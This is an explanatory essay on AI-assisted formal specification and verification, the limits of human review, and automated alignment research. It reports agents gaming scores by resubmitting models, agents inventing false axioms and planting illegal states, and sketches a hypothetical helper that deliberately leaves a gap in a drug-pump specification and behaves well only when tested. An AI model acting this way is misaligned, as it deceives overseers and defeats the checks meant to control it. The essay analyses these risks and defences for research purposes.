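In *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026), Claude wrote almost 18,000 lines of specifications and proofs to verify a program that solves a class of optimisation problems. The researchers found it very good at proving individual specifications, and the only part they still had to oversee was the design of the specifications. Their first prompts were ambiguous, and some of the resulting specifications were weaker than they had intended. They had little trouble getting Claude to fix these, because they knew the program and what they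 wanted to prove about it. A team specifying a new safety property would have less of this knowledge.

A project can look more complete than it is if people put off reviewing its formal statements. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a collection of economics and computer science papers that AI has helped translate into Lean. By July 2026 it contained 20 complete papers and 4 partial ones, with almost a million lines of code. Lean had checked the proofs, but people had done little of the "expensive" work of checking that the formal statements matched the papers.

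Machine time follows the opposite pattern. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports that ACCORD, a system for verifying C libraries, spent over 82 per cent of its machine time on proofs. A team that judges by machine time may therefore conclude that proofs are the bottleneck, even if its engineers spend most of their own time on specifications.

Developers can also save time on specifications by proving less about their code. *Pre-QED* (2026), a position paper, discusses a system that reuses fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that call a library with many different inputs to see if it crashes. The system automatically turns each harness into a theorem that the program never crashes, and an AI agent proves it. Developers then don't have to write a specification, but the theorem covers only the sequence of calls in that harness, so calling the whole library "verified" would be misleading.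 June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who head the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that specifications written by AI may similarly give developers a false sense of security.

Researchers could measure how much time AI saves on specifications by asking two groups to formalise the same requirements, one with AI and one without. They would need to record the hours each group spent and the errors left in its specifications, because a group can finish sooner by checking less. None of the figures above comes from such an experiment. Specula's agents took hours where members of the same research group had once spent months, which suggests that AI saves time, but the earlier work was on different systems.

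### What a tenfold speed-up is worth

An invented example shows how human review limits the gain. Suppose a specification takes ten weeks: seven for drafting and critique and three for human review. AI then makes drafting and critique ten times as fast, while review takes as long as before. The total falls to

7/10 + 3 = 3.7 weeks,

so the work goes 10/3.7 ≈ 2.7 times as fast. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

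| Effect of AI | Drafting and critique | Human review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Drafting and critique ten times as fast | 0.7 weeks | 3 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 2.7 |
| Drafting and critique instant | 0 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3.3 |
| Ten times as fast, but review takes twice as long | 0.7 weeks | 6 weeks | 6.7 weeks | 1.5 |

The last row is realistic if AI produces more text to review, or if its mistakes are harder to spot than a colleague's. For example, two of KaPilot's developers spent more than 30 hours sorting good drafts from bad. If the team skipped the review, it would finish in 0.7 weeks, about 14 times as fast as before, but nobody would have checked whether the specification matched the intent.

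The effect on a whole project is smaller still. If specification takes up 30 per cent of a project and nothing else changes, the project runs

1/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.37) ≈ 1.23

times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took.

Now suppose that proofs take up another 50 per cent of the project and AI makes them ten times as fast too. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.111 = 0.361 of its original time, so it runs about 2.8 times as fast. Human review of the specification takes no longer than before, but its share of the project grows from 9 per cent to 25 per cent. This is one reason why teams that can produce proofs quickly spend so much of their effort on specifications.

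### Automated alignment researchers

Much alignment research uses no formal specifications. The clearest measurement of how well AI can do such research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train ten alignment failures out of language models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

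For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. The score came from three to five benchmarks, each of which measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

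(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, closes half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent had to improve all of them to succeed. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also outperformed the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

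For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea, which the study team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. But on three of them, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

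Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, as researchers normally do. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Scores vary by chance, so the best of 150 will tend to look better than it is. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. They add that people at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and resources.

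In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 per cent. The released model scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. If that result holds up, it would save a great deal of work. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

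The agents in all these experiments had a measure of success, much as CryptoProver had its contracts. Chen and colleagues validated their benchmarks extensively before using them, and the agents' hours do not include that work. The paper also notes that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, leaving the agents nothing to optimise. A specification for avoiding harm has the same problem, because nobody has a reliable way to score the drafts.

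Even with a benchmark, progress may be slower on harder failures. The agents could try many methods because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, so a single test of a new method would also take days.

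## Does progress in AI make good specifications easier to obtain?

Dalrymple and colleagues argued in 2024 that progress in AI will make good specifications easier to obtain, because AI systems could suggest specifications, critique them and find cases where two candidates differ. Even if AI systems become very good at all three tasks, the conclusion depends on further premises that the paper leaves out.

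| Premise | Does the position paper state it? |
|---|---|
| Abler AI systems are better at proposing, critiquing and contrasting specifications. | Nearly. It lists these as things AI systems could do. |
| These tasks are what limits the quality of specifications. | No. |
| People can judge the results. | Not as part of the argument, though Level 5 of its ranking has people audit every part. |
| The accuracy that a specification needs does not rise faster than the help. | No, and a passage in the same section suggests that it might. |

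Whether the argument needs the last premise depends on what "good" means. A drug pump with a simple controller needs the same specification however much AI improves, so the other three premises are enough in that case. But the position paper is about advanced AI, where a good specification has to be accurate enough for the systems that will search for ways to satisfy it, and those systems are improving too.

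### Do abler models write better specifications?

Newer models produce far more usable drafts. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro Preview came from more drafts compiling, so the clearest improvement was in errors that a compiler can catch anyway. Among the drafts that compiled, 7 of 24 from GPT-4o (29 per cent) and 46 of 128 from Gemini (36 per cent) passed all the tests. These percentages probably understate the progress, because the few GPT-4o drafts that compiled were presumably for the easiest tasks. On short sentences about Java methods, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already get the meaning right at the first attempt about nine times in ten.

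AI could get better at writing specifications more slowly than at writing proofs, because specification is harder to train. A proof checker gives a system learning to write proofs a reliable score after every attempt. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it on mathematics, since software is messier and lacks the long-established rules of mathematics. Some skill does carry over. According to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), the company Axiom says that its system learned from mathematical proofs and then scored highly on a benchmark for verifying code. But such a benchmark doesn't test whether a system can work out what a hospital wants from a pump.

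### Is this the work that limits quality?

Proofs are becoming plentiful. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove about it. This makes specification the scarcer part of the work, but a shortage of suggestions and critiques isn't necessarily what limits it.

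The essay *how to solve secure program synthesis* attributes most of the difficulty to the interaction between people and machines. It calls getting specifications out of people an "extraordinarily challenging issue" and says that no automatic formalisation company is known to be working on it. Its suggestions include an interface in which people click through a program and write down what they expect of each part, and a tool that generates varied behaviours and asks users which are good or bad and why. It recommends building many such tools and trying them on users, because nobody yet knows which will work.

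AI suggestions help most when a requirement is common knowledge somewhere but nobody on the project has thought of it. No solver could discover that the pump's specification lacks a dose limit, but a language model trained on text about infusion pumps might well propose one, just as the model in Tagliaferro and colleagues' pipeline added a safe following distance for a robot. Suggestions help much less with a question the hospital has yet to decide, such as whether two approvals given in advance can cover two doses, because a model's answer would only be a guess.

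### Is judging easier than producing?

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields. For many problems in computer science, checking a solution seems to be much faster than finding one. Spectators can tell who is playing a sport well even if they can't play it, and reviewers spend hours evaluating research that took months. If alignment research is similar, people can hand much of it to AI systems and evaluate the results themselves.

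Some of the evidence on specifications fits this view. The novices who used PICK could not have written a temporal logic formula, but by judging traces they found the right one about as often as trained people wrote it.

Leike's argument works better for criticisms of a specification than for approvals. To show that a specification is too permissive, an AI critic needs only one behaviour that the specification allows but people do not intend to allow. For candidate A, the trace "approve, dose, dose" is enough, and a doctor can judge it in seconds. Showing that the specification is not too permissive means ruling out every such behaviour, and the critic has no equally short way to do that.

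John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the general rule that judging something is easier than producing it. One of his examples is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. The writer can choose a simple program, while the judge must handle any program. Similarly, an engineer who writes a specification can keep to formulas they understand, but an engineer who reviews one from an AI system may face thousands of lines in an unfamiliar style. Reviewers can recover some of the advantage by rejecting anything they find too complicated to judge, but they will lose some correct specifications.

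Wentworth also argues that people can't safely outsource work on a problem they don't understand, because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Beginners who have AI write their specifications are in this position. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, examines such a project in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*. Its specification, in Alloy, covers a system that imports files of security data. Write u for "the policy allows unsigned files", s for "this file is signed" and ∨ for "or". The specification defines when the system can import a file:

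canImport = u ∨ s

It then asserts, under the name "UnsignedImportMustBeDenied", that

(¬u ∧ ¬s) → ¬canImport.

If neither u nor s is true, then "u or s" is false, so the assertion follows from the definition alone. It could catch a later mistake in the definition, but it doesn't show whether the real system rejects unsigned files, though a beginner might think it does because of its reassuring name and the successful check.

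Experience reduces this problem but does not remove it. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. One was a wrong formal specification for a decompression step in ML-KEM, an encryption scheme. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, so its account is not neutral. If its account is right, specialists published a wrong formula even though they had an official standard to check it against.

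The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research explains why both views can be right. How easily people can judge research depends on its type. Some research tries to improve a score on a test, and some consists of experiments judged by their field's established methods. Conceptual research depends on arguments that people often have no agreed way to settle. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be the hardest to hand over to AI, but hopes that AI help with experiments will teach people how to evaluate it.

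Specifications vary in the same way. Chen and colleagues' agents had scores to improve, and they beat every human idea. Specifying an encryption method takes more judgment, but experts can compare the specification with the published standard and try it on sample inputs. Defining harm is conceptual work. Beckers and colleagues have found cases they think count against Richens and colleagues' definition, and vice versa. An AI system that proposed a third definition would have to persuade the same people, who don't agree on how to judge it.

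If people can't judge a result, they can try to judge the process that produced it, a distinction Carlsmith also draws. For example, if experts checked a thousand specifications written by a model and found that 990 were right, people might trust the model on a specification they can't check. That trust would only be justified if the model works as well on the unfamiliar task as on the familiar ones, and if it doesn't behave differently when it can detect that people will check a specification.

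### Does the required accuracy rise faster than the help?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI will make specifications easier to create, but they also warn that a specification "may need to be highly accurate", especially if it has to constrain a system with strong optimisation or planning abilities. As AI improves, it therefore gives better help with specifications, but the specifications also have to be more accurate.

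An invented example shows how the two interact. Let g be the share of possible solutions that meet the specification in an unintended and harmful way, and let N be the number of solutions an AI system tries. If it tries them at random, the probability that it comes across at least one harmful solution is

1 − (1 − g)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᵍᴺ.

With g at one in a million and N at 1,000, the risk is 0.1 per cent. Suppose each new generation of AI tries ten times as many solutions. The risk stays at 0.1 per cent only if each generation also helps people tighten the specification enough to remove 90 per cent of the remaining harmful solutions.

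| Share of the remaining harmful solutions that each generation removes | Risk at the start | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 3% | 64% |
| 90%, except that 1% of the original ones come from shared errors and always remain | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |

Even helpers that remove 80 per cent of the problem every time eventually fail. Shared errors do more damage here than in the calculation for a single critic, because the search keeps growing while the errors stay the same. Real systems don't search at random, and one that searches towards a gap would find it sooner.

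The outcome also depends on whether the property can be specified completely. A sorting program's output can be: once the specification requires ascending order and the same number of copies of each value as in the input, g is zero, and no search can find a wrong output that passes. Progress in AI then only helps, because the required accuracy has a ceiling. Nobody has found such a ceiling for "avoid harm". A fixed list of pathogens that a DNA synthesis machine must not make is an intermediate case, because the list becomes less adequate as AI systems get better at designing new pathogens.

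Before anybody relies on a specification, developers can also set their strongest system to search for odd ways of satisfying it, with as much computing power as the system will have in use. But somebody then has to recognise which of these solutions are unacceptable, whereas a system in use can exploit a gap without anyone recognising it. If the search produces 10,000 solutions and a doctor can judge 100 a day, the review takes 100 working days. AI systems could sort the solutions for the doctor, but any shared errors would affect the sorting as well.

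Developers can also lower the standard the specification has to meet by limiting how hard the system searches. This is one advantage of a specification that a system can satisfy completely. But a system that stops early may miss good solutions, and a competitor may be less cautious.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue in their position paper that sufficiently accurate world models will be possible by the time they are needed, although some critics think the world is too complex for this. They reason that the most worrying systems are ones that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument applies only partly to specifications. A system that plans around people's objections must be able to predict them, so it would contain some knowledge of what people want. But a system could cut off a hospital's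 power without knowing much about anybody's wishes, so dangerous abilities don't guarantee an equally good grasp of intent. Even if a system has this knowledge, people still have to extract it in a form they can check.

### A helper with aims of its own

So far the helpers have made mistakes or taken shortcuts to a better score. An AI system with aims of its own could also leave a gap on purpose. Suppose one helps to specify the drug pump and expects that it, or a copy of it, will later run the pump. It defines "approve" as any message on one particular hospital channel. Only doctors use that channel in the existing records, so every test based on those records passes. Once the system is running the pump, it sends the approvals over that channel itself.

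Ordinary tests are a poor defence against an AI that deliberately leaves a gap in a specification, because it can put the gap somewhere the tests don't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testing can't easily rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Such an AI could write excellent specifications whenever researchers had a reference answer, and people would trust it elsewhere because of that record. Known failures are less calculated. CryptoProver's agent invented false axioms and some of Specula's agents planted illegal states, apparently to complete the task at hand.

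One reply is to use several helpers. The position paper suggests that it may be desirable to use more than one safety specification, because a single adequate one is hard to write. If a system has to satisfy all of the specifications S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ, it can do only what every one of them allows:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ.

If one of these sets lies inside I, the combination does too, so one honest and competent helper is enough to close a gap the others left open. Dishonest helpers can still make the combination too strict. The engineers will notice at once if these helpers forbid every dose, but the helpers might instead forbid just enough to leave their preferred option as the only practical one.

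This protection fails if every helper leaves out the same requirement. Models that learned from similar text may do so by accident, and copies of one model with the same aims may do so without communicating. The team also needs to know that the helpers are different models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that could help by producing a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. However, the tool still uses about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally, and the proof doesn't show what the model was aiming at.

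Another reply is to keep the helper narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an agent that learns only from mathematics and computer science, interacts only with a theorem prover, and can only add to a library of formal facts. It would know little about the outside world and have few opportunities to seek power. They propose it for writing proofs, but it could also look for contradictions in a specification, derive consequences from it, and find traces that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. It could not point out that nurses share passwords, or that ten times the normal dose may kill, because it would never have learned about nurses or doses.

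Their plan for training such a system includes a way to judge translations into formal language without a person. A formal statement counts as a correct version of a textbook sentence if the system can prove it and, like the original, it helps prove other statements. This works in mathematics because later theorems depend on earlier ones, so a wrong version tends to cause problems in later proofs. Few requirements for a drug pump support other requirements in this way, so every other proof about the pump may still succeed even if the dose limit is missing or far too high.

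People can also accept only work they can check, whoever produced it, as they do with proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that it is a needle. The checker is also a different kind of program from the AI that writes the proof. The Hindustan Times calls modern AI models "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's checker "hyper-literal". Software can check a distinguishing case too, by confirming that one candidate specification accepts it and the other rejects it. A dishonest helper could still choose which cases to show, so it is safer to have a solver generate them, as PICK does.

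No checker can confirm that a specification matches the intent, so people still have to judge that. FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and running code, and Help Net Security reports that its developers do not promise that the three agree. Somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand, using an interactive visualiser the developers provide. In DeepMind's project on Signal, according to ETV Bharat, AI agents chose which one per cent of the codebase people should re-examine, which is tolerable because Lean had checked the rest. Human experts still reviewed all the specifications.

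Distrust also makes the specification longer. If people trust the system that writes a program, they can specify a few security properties and leave the rest to it. *how to solve secure program synthesis* asks whether people who really don't trust the system would have to specify every aspect of the program. Tweag (2026) published a small experiment close to that extreme, in which an engineer set out to write only specifications and have a language model generate all the code. The engineer found the model's ability to write proofs very promising but was not convinced that tight specifications are a good or efficient way to program.

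*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that formal models written quickly with AI may be correct but very hard to prove anything about. The team then has to rewrite the model, or let an AI system do so, and check each new version against the intent again. Each revision gives an untrustworthy AI system another opportunity to make the model depart from that intent, when everyone mainly wants to complete the proof.

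### False security

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn that AI-written specifications may create a false sense of security. Inc. Russia gives no reasons for their warning, but one is that people who write a specification by hand have to decide what each term means, and they often discover cases they had not thought about. If an AI system writes the specification and the proof, the developers get the same certificate without having made those decisions.

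The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* that people who check AI-written code by hand don't save much time overall, but that if the AI also proves the code correct, they can use it "without having to even look at it". Skipping the code review is reasonable in that case, but people should still review the specification.

Even developers who write their own specifications can expect too much of a proof. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, thinks people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and does not feel confident in a system just because someone calls it that. Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial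 interest in making this point, but Fonseca and colleagues also found flaws in three systems with published proofs.

False security matters most if it changes what people do. A team that knows its specification is rough will keep its tests, monitoring and limits on what the system may do. If a team drops these because its system is labelled "verified", a weak specification can leave the system less safe than no specification would.

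### How much of alignment depends on the specification?

The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that Casper and colleagues updated in 2026, divides technical AI safety into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It divides development into specifying the behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification and verifying that it does. Better specifications would help with all of these, since auditors and monitors also need to know what counts as a failure. But better specifications would not produce a system that behaves as specified, or detect an attack on it after release.

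Dalrymple and colleagues summarise several reasons to worry about advanced AI. One is the gap between what people specify and what they intend. Another is that an AI system may fail to adopt a goal even if people specified it correctly. Their example is a system trained on human feedback, which might get the highest reward by taking control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what people want.

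A less dramatic failure can happen with the pump if the specification is right but the controller learns something else. Suppose the developers train a controller to follow candidate B, which matches their intent exactly. In training, a green light comes on with every approval, and the controller learns to wait for the light. It scores perfectly, but on a ward where the light also signals a full battery, it gives doses that nobody approved.

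In the guaranteed safe approach, a verifier can make up for this. If the verifier can show that the AI system or its output satisfies the specification, the guarantee does not depend on how developers built the system or whether they can interpret it. Software that checks each proposed dose against candidate B and the approval record will block the doses that follow the battery signal, whatever the controller has learned. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) describes a startup that hopes to sell a similar check. The company says its product withholds an AI model's answer unless it can prove the answer correct under the rules of the field, starting with areas such as tax and medical diagnosis. Much of tax law is already written as rules, but in diagnosis somebody would first have to decide which rules make an answer correct.

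Having a verifier reject bad outputs does not make the controller produce good ones. If the controller never learns to wait for approvals, the verifier will keep blocking it, and patients will stay in pain. The check also has to cover every way the system can affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and they propose building up from simple devices that reveal any tampering.

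A verifier needs a better specification if the system it checks doesn't share the intent of the people who wrote the specification. A controller that sets drug doses and has learned to care for patients will usually give a sensible dose even if the specification sets no limit, but one that is only trying to get past the verifier will use any gap that serves its purpose. The specification can therefore be less accurate if the system has been trained to want the right things, though a good one still reduces the damage if that training fails.

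Developers can also depend less on getting the goal right in advance. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the position paper discusses as another source of specifications, a person and an AI system play a game with the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system can do well only by learning from the person, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction instead of pursuing a fixed goal. Developers would then verify that the system benefits the person within this game. They would still have to specify the game, including how the person's behaviour reveals his or her preferences. For example, if they assume that a doctor who doesn't object has approved, the system may mistake a sleeping doctor's silence for approval.
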